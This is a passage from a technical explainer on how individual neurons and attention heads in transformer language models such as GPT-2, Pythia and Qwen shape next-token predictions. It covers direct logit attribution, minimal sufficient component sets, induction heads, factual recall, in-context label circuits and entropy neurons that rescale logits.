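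The figure of 53 depends on cancelling the small positive contributions against the negative ones, which gives the large contributions all the credit. The negative contributions could equally well be cancelled against the large positive ones. Oskin defends the choice by arguing that most of the cancelling contributions have little to do with the particular prediction. A fixed linear map, the same for every text, reproduced about 74% of what a typical layer added to the residual stream. Removing the components with the largest net contributions also affected the predicted token more specifically than removing components chosen by size regardless of sign. With 16 components removed, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in other tokens' logits under the first method and 2.9 times under the second.

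That seems a good reason to use the net count to explain one prediction, but a weaker reason to use it to judge how well a neuron's activation tracks a logit across many texts. Thousands of small contributions can nearly cancel in every text and still leave a remainder that varies from one text to the next. This remainder is part of R, the rest of the logit, and its variation lowers the neuron's correlation with the logit even if none of the small contributors matters much by itself.

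In the second step, Oskin removed components in order of contribution until the model's prediction changed. This took a median of 13 components, counting only the 73% of predictions that could be changed this way. Removing the same number of random components rarely changed the prediction.

The third step is to find how few components can produce the prediction. At the position where the model makes the prediction, Oskin kept a small set of components, set all the others to zero, and let the remaining ones recompute their outputs. Earlier positions ran as usual. If the model no longer produced the token, the search added components that supplied the missing inputs. Once the model produced it again, the search removed every component that wasn't needed. Eight components were enough to produce the token. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions, and the eight with the largest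 contributions did so in only 7%, since a neuron with a large contribution may depend on others that were set to zero.

Eight can do what normally takes 53 partly because zeroing the rest also removes the support for competing tokens. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model made with nothing kept. The search also starts from the known answer, so it shows that a small set exists but doesn't provide a way to predict that set. In similar searches on twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, typical set sizes ranged from two to sixteen components.

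The same prediction often has more than one such set. Oskin ran the search again from a random starting point and measured the Jaccard overlap between the two resulting sets, which is the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both. The average overlap was 0.31, about what two sets of eight would score if they shared four members (0.33). In a fifth of cases, the two sets shared no members. These are alternative sets for one prediction in one text, so they show redundancy but don't show that the model uses different components in different texts.

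Another of Oskin's comparisons uses pairs of texts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. For a token that is the top prediction in one text but not the other, it lists the sixteen components that contribute most to that token in each text. In the main model, the typical overlap between the two lists was 0.33, equivalent to sharing eight of the sixteen. In the original GPT-2 it was 0.39. So even when the last four tokens are identical, about half of a token's top contributors may differ. A neuron that is important to the token in one text can easily be a minor contributor in the other, which produces misses.

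The individual contributions are also imprecise. Oskin compared what each component wrote with the direction in the residual stream that would favour the predicted token. A typical contributor had a cosine similarity of 0.07 with that direction, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the strongest had 0.156. Their sum had a similarity of 0.45. The sum is a closer match because the parts that favour the token add together, while the rest point in unrelated directions and add up more slowly. For example, the sum of fifty equally large and mutually perpendicular vectors, each with a similarity of 0.07, would have a similarity of 0.07 × √50, or about 0.5.

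### Circuits for making verbs agree

A set of neurons that produces one prediction in one text may not work in other texts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that control the whole behaviour of making a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the top ones, and set each of the others to its average activation.

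About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200, roughly one in 2,300 of the model's neurons, reproduced nearly all of the logit difference. That is many more than Oskin's eight, but the task is harder. The neurons have to work on sentences they were not chosen on, including ones with another noun between subject and verb, and they have to preserve the size of the model's preference as well as its direction. Arora and colleagues also count a neuron twice if it matters at two positions in the text. Their count includes neurons that register whether the subject is plural, long before the verb, so only some of the 200 can be promoting the verb directly.

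In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much smaller group in Pythia-1b, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons respond to the subject, the head carries the information forward, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb, some favouring the correct form and some opposing it. Replacing the whole group's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them instead with activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the preference 83% of the way to its value in that sentence. Swapping the head and all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, moved it 88% of the way.

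Yao and colleagues call the group sufficient in a different sense from Oskin. They leave the rest of the model running normally, while Oskin switches the rest off at that position, so the counts of 18 and eight measure different things. Yao and colleagues also chose some of the neurons by hand, and they don't regard the group as the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the information.

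Their work on earlier stages of training suggests that the spread changes as a model trains. Pythia-1b could already make verbs agree after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but it used many neurons to do so. Later in training, fewer neurons at the subject had the same amount of control over the verb. The decline was uneven, with 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and back up to 41 at step 50,000. In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, the number also mostly fell, and the two main exceptions were runs in which the training loss had spiked. A neuron's correlation with its token may therefore change during training even while the model's behaviour stays the same.

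### When one neuron is nearly enough

The ensemble formula assumes that all neurons contribute equally. If one of sixteen independent neurons has a contribution with four times the standard deviation of each of the others, its correlation with the logit is 4 ÷ √(16 + 15), or 0.72 instead of 0.25. Its activation then predicts the logit well, even though the other fifteen still contribute.

A Sudoku-playing model contains neurons that dominate in this way. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of solved puzzles. Each placement token puts one of nine digits in one of 81 cells, so there are 729 of them. In the final MLP layer they found 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and the other ten have two.

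Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons on 1,000 boards where two cells each had a single possible digit. The model was about to fill one of the cells, and they replaced the activation of that cell's neuron or neurons with an average. The logit of that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59, while the logit of the other cell's correct digit rose by about 0.7. These neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer could have offset the change or added to it.

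This is about as strong an effect as one could expect from a single neuron. But the neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount, so it doesn't choose the digit. Earlier layers work that out, and before the final MLP layer the correct digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.77% of cases. The neuron makes the model fill that cell now.

Even here, activation only partly predicts the next token. On the boards with two such cells, the model split its probability about evenly between the two correct placements. The neurons for both cells should have been active, but only one placement could come next, so one of them must have been active for a token that didn't follow.

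Arora and colleagues found a similar division of labour in language. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, rescaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The same neuron had this effect for many different capitals, so it can't be what makes the model choose Austin. It seems to make the model answer with a capital, while other components determine which one.

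One neuron therefore seems to be nearly enough when the prediction depends on a single clear condition, the neuron detects that condition reliably, and the rest of the model has already determined everything else. The " an" neuron comes fairly close. The choice of article depends mainly on whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, and once the model has narrowed the options to an indefinite article, only " a" and " an" are likely. Patching the neuron alone recovered half of the logit difference between the apple and lemon prompts.

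For most words, the prediction depends on many weak contributions. In one of Oskin's examples, the model predicted " have" with a probability of 33% after a passage ending "When everything is going well then you just". It took 42 components to reach 90% of the net logit. A set of 18 components, seven of them attention channels, could produce the word without the others. Only one of the 18, an attention channel in layer 1, changed the prediction when Oskin removed it from the intact model.

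## Can attention heads supply the prediction instead?

Miller and Neo's second explanation was that attention heads might predict the token. A head can do this without the neuron by writing in the token's direction in the residual stream. The token may then be the top prediction even when the neuron is inactive, which weakens the link between activation and prediction. A head can also, even at the same time, write something that activates the neuron, which then raises the token's logit and strengthens the link.

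### How a head promotes a word

Unlike a neuron, a head has no fixed congruence with a token, because what it writes depends on what it reads. At each position in the text so far, the head has an attention weight and a value vector, which holds the information it takes from that position. An output matrix converts the value vector into something the head can add to the stream. One position's contribution to a token's logit is therefore

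attention weight × (output matrix × value vector) · unembedding vector

divided by the scale of the final normalisation, as for a neuron. Adding up all the positions gives the head's direct effect.

A head can attend strongly to the right place and still add nothing to the correct token's logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the answer to a question is "Yuki" and the passage that reveals it mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but its output is perpendicular to the direction for "Yuki", so it adds about 0 to that logit. Another head has an attention weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3.

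The simplest way for heads to promote a word is to copy it from earlier in the text. Take "Mr Lemon was late. Nobody blamed Mr", where the next token should be " Lemon":

1. At " Lemon", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record of "Mr" to the stream at " Lemon".
2. At the second "Mr", a head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token, so most of its attention goes to " Lemon".
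3. The later head takes the identity of " Lemon" from that position and writes it into the stream at the second "Mr", which raises the logit of " Lemon".

Researchers call the later head an induction head. With the same weights, it can copy many different tokens, including names that no neuron specifically promotes. In a repeated phrase, it could also copy " an".

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested copying by changing only the word available to copy. They gave Pythia models sentences about two people, such as Mary and John going to a store, that end with "John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models prefer "John", the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that contribute to this mistake and replaced the value vectors at the first "John" with ones from a sentence that had the other name there. In all four models,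 the heads' contribution moved away from "John" and towards the substituted name, so the heads were passing on whichever name stood at that position. The correct name's lead over its strongest rival grew by between 0.21 and 0.97 logits.

Larger models also depend on a limited number of heads to find answers in a text. Gema and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long passage and asked questions that the model could not answer by copying a word from that sentence. They ranked the heads by how much each head's output from the relevant sentence pushed the model towards the answer, compared with its output from the rest of the passage. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the model's score for overlap with the right answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402, and the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training.

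To check that the score didn't fall simply because the disabled heads write towards the answer, Gema and colleagues also disabled heads that write strongly towards it but mostly from outside the relevant sentence. The score stayed near its original level. They also ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B by activation patching, and only two heads were in the top ten of both this ranking and the original one. Evidently, the heads that write most of an answer are not always the ones that affect it most.

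### Recalling a fact

Copying can't explain how a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", because "Italy" isn't in the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues found that heads still account for most of the answer's logit in Pythia-2.8b, over 106 prompts covering ten kinds of fact.

| Components | What they promote in the Colosseum example | Share of the right answer's logit, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
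| Heads reading mainly the subject | "Italy" and related words such as "Rome" | 18% |
| Heads reading mainly the relation | Many countries | 24% |
| Heads reading both | Many countries, especially "Italy" | 27% |
| MLP layers | Many countries, without favouring "Italy" | 30% |

The three groups of heads together supply 69% of the support for the answer. These figures leave out several components that lower the answer's logit.

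One of the heads reading both added about 1.26 to the logit of "Italy", of which 0.96 came from the words "The Colosseum". The same head added 1.59 to "France" when the prompt was about the Eiffel Tower and 1.11 to "India" when it was about the Taj Mahal. A neuron could promote all three countries only by promoting them together each time it fired. The MLP layers as a whole did roughly this, raising the logits of many countries by amounts that barely depended on the subject. A neuron that promotes "Italy" along with other countries would then be active before "France" as well, so we could predict from its activation that a country was coming, but not which one.

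Heads are not perfectly selective either. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some heads still promoted "basketball". The right answer gets the highest score because it is the only one that both the subject and the relation support.

Chughtai and colleagues measured how much each group of components mattered by removing its direct contribution to the logits and leaving everything else in place. For questions about countries, the model's loss increased by 710% when they removed the contribution of the heads that read the relation, and by 207% when they removed the contribution of the MLP layers. For questions about sports, the increases were 254% for the heads and 483% for the MLP layers. So even within factual recall, MLP neurons matter more for some predictions than for others.

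The shares also go to whichever component wrote to the logits last. Earlier research found that MLP layers look up facts about the Colosseum at the position of its name, before any attention head moves them to the end of the prompt. Neurons may therefore retrieve a fact that a head then writes to the logits. These roles differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking early MLP layers does the most damage to recall in most GPT models, whereas early attention layers matter most in most Qwen models.

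A single head can sometimes determine which of two answers the model gives. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told Pythia-1.4b that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for Poland's capital. The model could answer "Warsaw", which it had memorised in training, or "London", from the prompt. They calculated how much each of the 384 heads added to one city's logit relative to the other's, and found a head in layer 15 that consistently added more to the memorised city's logit.

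They then multiplied this head's value vectors by a constant. On 100 prompts where the model had given the memorised answer, a factor of −0.7 switched 86% of the answers to the city in the prompt. On all 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

The negative factor exaggerates the head's importance in an ordinary run. Suppose the head normally adds 2 to Warsaw's lead over London. Removing it would lower the lead by 2, but multiplying its output by −0.7 makes it subtract 1.4, which lowers the lead by 3.4. The experiment therefore shows that the head can control the answer, but not how many memorised answers depend on it. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%.

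The head also seems to specialise in geography. Its strongest output directions correspond largely to geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same factor to a dataset with many other kinds of fact, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither.

### Why the heads that find an answer may write little of it

In the capitals example, the most influential head also wrote directly towards its answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a different arrangement in Qwen3-4B-Base. The prompts list short sentences with made-up labels. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labelled "bar", and a sentence about a pleasant evening is labelled "foo". The model must then label a new sentence. Nothing in its training taught it that "bar" marks a complaint, so it has to get the answer from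 the prompt.

Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label, in nats. For one-token labels, this equals the difference between the two logits. They added up every component's direct contribution to the margin and checked the total against the model's output. In the table below, the middle column is for prompts with twelve labelled examples, and the last column shows the change when they flipped the class so that the other label became correct.

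| Part of the model | Contribution to the margin (nats) | Change when the class flips (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLP layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

The two groups of attention layers together contributed 0.80 nats, more than the whole margin, and the late MLP layers slightly offset this. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats. When the class flipped, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change and 46 accounted for 80%. This is far more spread out than the control Yu and colleagues found in one head, although they rescaled the head, which measures something different from adding up direct contributions.

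Most of the heads that find the answer are in layers that write little of it. About ninety heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the new sentence's class with the classes of the examples and collect the matching labels. Removing twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats.

A reader's output is a vector with many dimensions, and a token's logit depends directly only on the part that lies along the token's unembedding vector. The rest can still affect which label later layers produce, so a reader can have a large effect without writing much to the logits. To find out where the readers' output goes, Gao and Gao ran the model on a prompt with the class flipped and copied the outputs of twenty readers from that run into the original run. In prompts with rare words as labels, this changed the margin by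 −1.08 nats, or 60% of the full difference between the two prompts. When they also held the inputs of the late attention heads at their original values, so that the copied outputs could not affect those heads, the effect shrank to −0.81 nats. Holding the inputs of the late MLP layers as well reduced it to −0.39 nats.

About a quarter of the readers' effect passed through late attention heads, which turn the collected labels into logits. Roughly 40% passed through late MLP layers, and only about a third reached the logits directly. In SmolLM3-3B, much of the effect also passed through late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late layers fixed removed none of the effect, so the readers there don't seem to depend on those layers.

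Direct contributions also poorly predicted the effect of removing heads. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the 0.68-nat margin by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, and the confidence interval included zero. Their account covers only a choice between two labels for short sentences, with at most twelve examples. In that setting, though, a search for neurons congruent with "foo" or "bar" would miss most of what produces the answer.

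### Heads that activate the neuron

Both kinds of head can contribute to the same task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) identifies the 20 most important heads at the last token when GPT-J adds two numbers. Eleven of them mainly pass the two numbers to later MLP layers. Five take the sum from earlier MLP layers and write it to the logits, and the other four pass a mixture of the numbers and their sum to later MLP layers.

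Neo and colleagues did the main study of neurons that promote a single word. They scored each neuron in GPT-2 Large by its highest congruence with any token in the vocabulary and kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers, where most tokens have their most congruent neuron. From 10,000 texts in The Pile, they chose the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. To make the relevant context easier to see, they cut words from the start of each text as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation.

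For each text, they calculated how much every attention head contributed to the neuron's input:

head attribution score = head's output · neuron's input weights

As in direct logit attribution, the total is the sum of one term for each head, plus terms for the embedding and the earlier MLP layers. A head counted as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.

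The score measures how much a head changes the neuron's input, not how much it changes the activation. Suppose a head adds 2 to the input. If the other terms add up to 1, the input rises from 1 to 3, and GELU turns this into an increase in activation from about 0.84 to 3.00. If the other terms add up to −5, the input rises to −3 and the activation stays near zero, so the head has almost no effect despite having the same score. Neo and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing texts where the neuron was highly active, but the scores could mislead on other texts.

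Some heads activated a neuron only in particular phrases. One head activated the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". One head activated the "number" neuron for rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another activated it for identification numbers, such as "passport number". The neuron promotes the same word in each case, but different parts of the text activate it.

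To see how general this was, Neo and colleagues took heads that were active in 25% to 75% of a neuron's top texts and had GPT-4 describe how the texts where each head was active differed from the rest. GPT-4 then used its description to predict whether the head would be active in ten new texts. Their explanation score averages how often GPT-4 was right when it predicted "active" and how often it was right when it predicted "inactive". Random guessing would score about 0.5.

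The mean score was 0.575 with 20 texts, 0.571 with 10 and 0.565 with 30, so the typical description was only slightly better than guessing. The "as" and "number" heads are among the clearer cases. Scores were still higher than for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers, and smaller GPT-2 models and two Pythia models gave similar results.

GPT-4's limits may explain some of the low scores. Certain heads were active only when a phrase was about to repeat, the pattern induction heads respond to. GPT-4 missed the repetition and described one set of such texts as containing "a more complex context". Copying also doesn't seem to always bypass the neuron, since these heads helped activate it.

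Neo and colleagues also set individual heads to zero and measured the probability of the neuron's token. The probability fell more in texts where the head was expected to be active than in other texts. This difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 models they tested, but the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. This may be because other heads respond to the same phrases, or because backup heads take over when one is missing.

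This supports a link between the head and the token, but it doesn't show that the head acts through the neuron. The head may also promote the token directly, and zeroing the head removes both effects. Holding the neuron at its original activation while removing the head would separate them. The study also covers only whole words, texts of at most 100 tokens and the neurons' strongest activations, so it can't show how often the model predicts "number" when the "number" neuron's activation is low.

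### Why the link changes with context

Whether a head promotes a token without also activating that token's neuron depends partly on which comes first. The " an" neuron's input weights are congruent with its own token, so a head in an earlier layer that writes towards " an" will usually raise the neuron's input too. Some of the correlation between the neuron's activation and the prediction is then due to the head. Heads in layers 32 to 35 of GPT-2 Large come after the neuron and cannot affect its activation at that position, so they can supply " an" while the neuron's activation stays low. In Qwen3-4B, too, the heads that write most of the label are in the last six of 36 layers, after most of the model's neurons. A neuron in the final MLP layer comes after every head, so a head can avoid activating it only by writing in a direction to which it barely responds.

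The same neuron's activation can therefore correlate strongly with its token's logit in one kind of text, while the neuron is inactive in another. Suppose half of a sample is ordinary prose, where the neuron's contribution to the logit has a mean of 2 and an SD of 1, and the rest of the logit varies independently with an SD of 0.75. In that half, the neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.8 with the logit. The other half is repeated passages, where late attention heads copy the token and the neuron's activation is always zero. The logit varies just as much there, but none of the variation comes from the neuron.

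The correlation over the whole sample depends on how much the average logit differs between the prose and the repeated passages. If the average is the same in both, the correlation is 0.33, which is far lower than in the prose alone and higher than in the repeated passages alone. If the average is 3 higher in the prose, perhaps because the token is more common there, the correlation rises to 0.84. That is higher than in the prose alone, even though the neuron does nothing in half of the sample.

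## How can a neuron change a token's probability other than by raising its logit?

A neuron's activation could track its token's logit perfectly and still fail to predict the token, because the softmax makes each token's probability depend on every logit. This is the basis of Miller and Neo's third explanation, that the neuron's activation also goes along with higher logits for other tokens. A neuron can also make a token more likely without directly adding to its logit, by lowering a competitor's logit, by changing how much the final normalisation shrinks all the logits, or by activating a later component that promotes the token.

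### Competition between tokens

Suppose " an" has a logit of 2, " a" has a logit of 3, and all the other tokens together behave like one token with a logit of 1. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. The probability of " an" is therefore 7.4 ÷ 30.2, or 24.5%. The table shows what happens when a neuron changes some of these logits.

| Change to the logits | " an" | " a" | All other tokens |
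|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| " an" rises by 1 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| Both articles rise by 1 | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| " an" rises by 1, " a" by 1.2 | 22.4% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| " a" falls by 1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |

The logit of " an" rises by 1 in three of these rows, but its probability nearly doubles in one, barely moves in another and falls in the other. In the last row, its logit doesn't change, but its probability rises by more than two thirds.

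The general rule is

new probability = old probability × e^(change in the token's logit) ÷ average of e^(change) over all tokens

where the average weights each token by its old probability. A token gains only if its own factor is larger than this average. In the fourth row it isn't, because " a" rises slightly more than " an" and has two thirds of the weight.

The weighting also means that raising a rival token's logit has a noticeable effect only where the rival is already plausible. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logits of both " though" and " however", in a context where " though" has a probability of 30%. If " however" has a probability of 50%, the neuron raises " though" only to 34%. If " however" has 0.1%, perhaps because the grammar rules it out, " though" rises to 54%. The activation and its direct effect on the logit are the same in both cases, so a plot of the probability of "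 though" against the activation would show points at both 34% and 54% for the same activation.

A neuron can also raise a token's probability by lowering the logits of other tokens. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues describe in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logits of tokens containing an open parenthesis. The other tokens gain the probability these lose, in proportion to the probability each already had. The token " an" would gain too, but noticeably only where a parenthesis had been likely.

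### Why a neuron promotes more than one token

A neuron almost inevitably promotes several tokens. GPT-2 Small has far more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions (768), so the tokens' unembedding vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other. Output weights that point towards one token's vector will usually point partly towards others, especially those of tokens the model uses in similar ways.

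Spelling variants such as " an" and "An" are the mildest case. They seldom compete, because the context usually determines which form fits. Gurnee and colleagues also describe partition neurons, which divide most of the vocabulary in two. One of them raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest. It raises " an", but it should raise " a" about as much, so it has little effect on the choice between them.

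Near-synonyms compete more directly. A neuron that promotes both " though" and " however" may help the model signal that a contrast is coming, and other components can then determine which word is used. The neuron affects the choice between the two words only through the difference between its congruences with them. If these are 5.0 and 4.8, the neuron has a large effect on both logits but almost none on which word is more likely.

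Some neurons promote several unrelated groups of tokens. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, separate these groups using only the model's weights. Their method starts from a neuron's weight vector and searches for a nearby vector that has large dot products with a few tokens and small ones with the rest. It then masks those tokens and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. They call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. They applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

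To test whether the channels in a neuron's output weights are separate, researchers removed one channel and fed the remaining weights into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87 to 90 percent. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised that frequency by 14 to 24 percent on average, with wide variation. This suggests that the channels are largely separate in the weights. But when the neuron fires, it multiplies all its output weights by the same number, so it promotes every channel's tokens at once.

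On the input side, different texts can activate the same neuron through different channels of its gate weights. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed the channel that best matched a text, the neuron's activation on that text fell almost to zero, while removing another channel barely changed it. So a neuron could fire because of one subject and promote words from another.

This probably does little harm to the model's predictions. If an irrelevant group has 0.1% of the probability, adding 1 to its logits lowers every other token's probability by less than 0.2% of its value. It matters more for predicting the next token from the activation, which also requires knowing which of the neuron's groups suits the context. The repeating test examined the weight vectors in isolation, so it didn't measure how often two of a neuron's groups are plausible in the same sentence.

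### Changing the scale of every logit

Gurnee and colleagues found an unusual kind of neuron by looking for large weights. Weight decay shrinks weights during training, so a neuron that keeps large ones is probably doing something useful. In one GPT-2 Medium model, neuron 945 of the last layer had the 15th largest weights of all the neurons, but its effect on the logits varied the least from token to token. A last-layer neuron like this can have much effect only through the final normalisation.

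If a neuron writes a long vector that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, LayerNorm's divisor rises and the part of the residual stream that determines the logits shrinks. All the logits then move closer together, much as they do when the temperature is raised. This flattens the distribution, so its entropy rises. Gurnee and colleagues named neurons with this effect "entropy neurons".

If the scale grows by half in the example with the two articles, the logits of 2, 3 and 1 become 1.33, 2 and 0.67. The probability of " an" rises from 24.5% to 28.9%, although its logit has fallen by a third, and " a" drops from 66.5% to 56.3%. Flattening the distribution raises the probability of any token whose logit is below the probability-weighted average, about 2.6 here, and lowers the probability of any token above it. In a real vocabulary, thousands of unlikely tokens share the gain, so even the second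 most likely token can lose probability.

Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly large values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Increasing the entropy neuron's activation sharply raised both the scale and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the true next token. Neuron 2882 in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.886, and increasing its activation lowered both the scale and the entropy.

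A neuron can shrink the stream only if the stream already has a component along the line the neuron writes to. Suppose the stream has a length of 6 along the pair's shared line and 8 in the other directions, for a total length of 10. Adding 2 along the line increases the total to 11.3, and subtracting 2 reduces it to 8.9. If the stream had a total length of 10 but no component along the line, adding 2 along the line would increase the total to only 10.2, which helps explain why an entropy neuron would need large weights.

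Fixing an activation at a large value doesn't show what the neuron does at its usual values. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where increasing the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so they suspected the mechanism was more complicated.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They chose six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and replaced each one's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens. They measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the normalisation's divisor change and once holding it fixed. The two results differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for 100 random neurons. For some entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed most of the effect. Direct logit attribution would miss all of the effect that comes through the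 divisor.

Stolfo and colleagues also used a singular value decomposition to sort the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. In GPT-2 Small, the amplification drops sharply to nearly zero for about the last dozen of the 768 directions, which they call an effective null space. All six neurons write almost entirely into this space. The team found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B and two Pythia models.

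Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm's varying divisor. The entropy neurons in these models are inactive, as one would expect if they work by changing the divisor. The models lost little accuracy overall, but the GPT-2 XL version became extremely overconfident on a few passages from The Pile. Its average loss on The Pile was 130, against 2.4 for the original model, while the median losses were 1.09 and 1.01. The few passages contained tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning text, such as control characters, so the missing entropy neurons may not be the cause of the overconfidence.

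### When entropy neurons fire

Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the six neurons, number 2378 in layer 11, in more detail. They capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. The neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right and reduced it where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had spelled the word differently. The neuron's activation was high at that point, which reduced the loss from the mistake.

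Repeated text strongly activates this neuron. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of ordinary text twice in a row. During the second copy, the model can predict each token very confidently by copying from the first. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which means the neuron's higher activation had been making the model much less confident.

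Induction heads help activate this neuron. Stolfo and colleagues forced three of them to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches them off. The neuron's activation then fell almost to its level in the first copy. So when induction heads promote a token by copying it, they can also activate a neuron that lowers that token's probability. The neuron's activation is associated with repeated text of any kind, whatever the next token is.

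Entropy neurons also make other neurons' effects harder to predict. If the " an" neuron adds 1.5 to its token's logit at a scale of 4, it adds only 1.2 at a scale of 5 with the same activation and congruence.

Stolfo and colleagues found a second family of neurons that regulate confidence, called token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. A model with no information about the next token does best to predict these frequencies, and Pythia 410M's predictions moved closer to them as its entropy rose. To identify the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, then restored only the part of the logits that follows token frequency. For token frequency neurons, this reversed much of the change in loss from the replacement.

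This would also affect the choice of article. Suppose " a" is seven times as common as " an", so their log frequencies differ by about 1.95. A neuron that shifts every logit by −0.2 times its token's log frequency would raise the logit of " an" by 0.39 relative to that of " a", only because " an" is rarer. This would multiply the ratio of the probability of " an" to that of " a" by about 1.5.

Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M brings predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, the opposite of what one might expect. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, and that the neuron corrects for this.

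### How empty is the null space?

Entropy neurons can change a model's answer as well as its confidence, which they could hardly do if they only changed the scale. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested them on prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally continues with "English", but it continued with "Japanese" after they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages.

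Such switches were uncommon. Phi-1.5 switched to the word in the prompt on 0.4% of the prompts it had answered from memory, against 0.2% when Tighidet and colleagues averaged out random neurons instead. The difference was clearer on prompts where its answer had matched neither its memory nor the prompt. It switched to the word in the prompt on 2.5% of these, against 0.3% for random neurons. On the same kind of prompt, Llama-3-8B made this switch 6.2% of the time, GPT-2 3.3% and Pythia-1.4B 2%. In Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, the total number of switches differed less from the number with random neurons.

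A change of scale cannot explain the switches in Llama-3-8B. Its RMSNorm has no learned offset, so a change of scale multiplies every logit by the same positive number without changing their order. The neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer could have changed the order either. The neurons must therefore have affected some logits more than others. Unlike the neurons in GPT-2, they also had smaller output weights than most, so a large effect on the scale is less likely. In models with LayerNorm, the learned offset isn't divided by the scale, so rescaling could in principle reorder two nearly tied tokens.

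*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) offers a reason why such neurons can have a direct effect. Xu took the final residual stream state for 1,024 web documents in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. In each document, Xu isolated the part of the state lying in the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced it with its average. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions. Xu kept the scale fixed throughout, so these changes could not act by altering the scale, as entropy neurons are thought to do.

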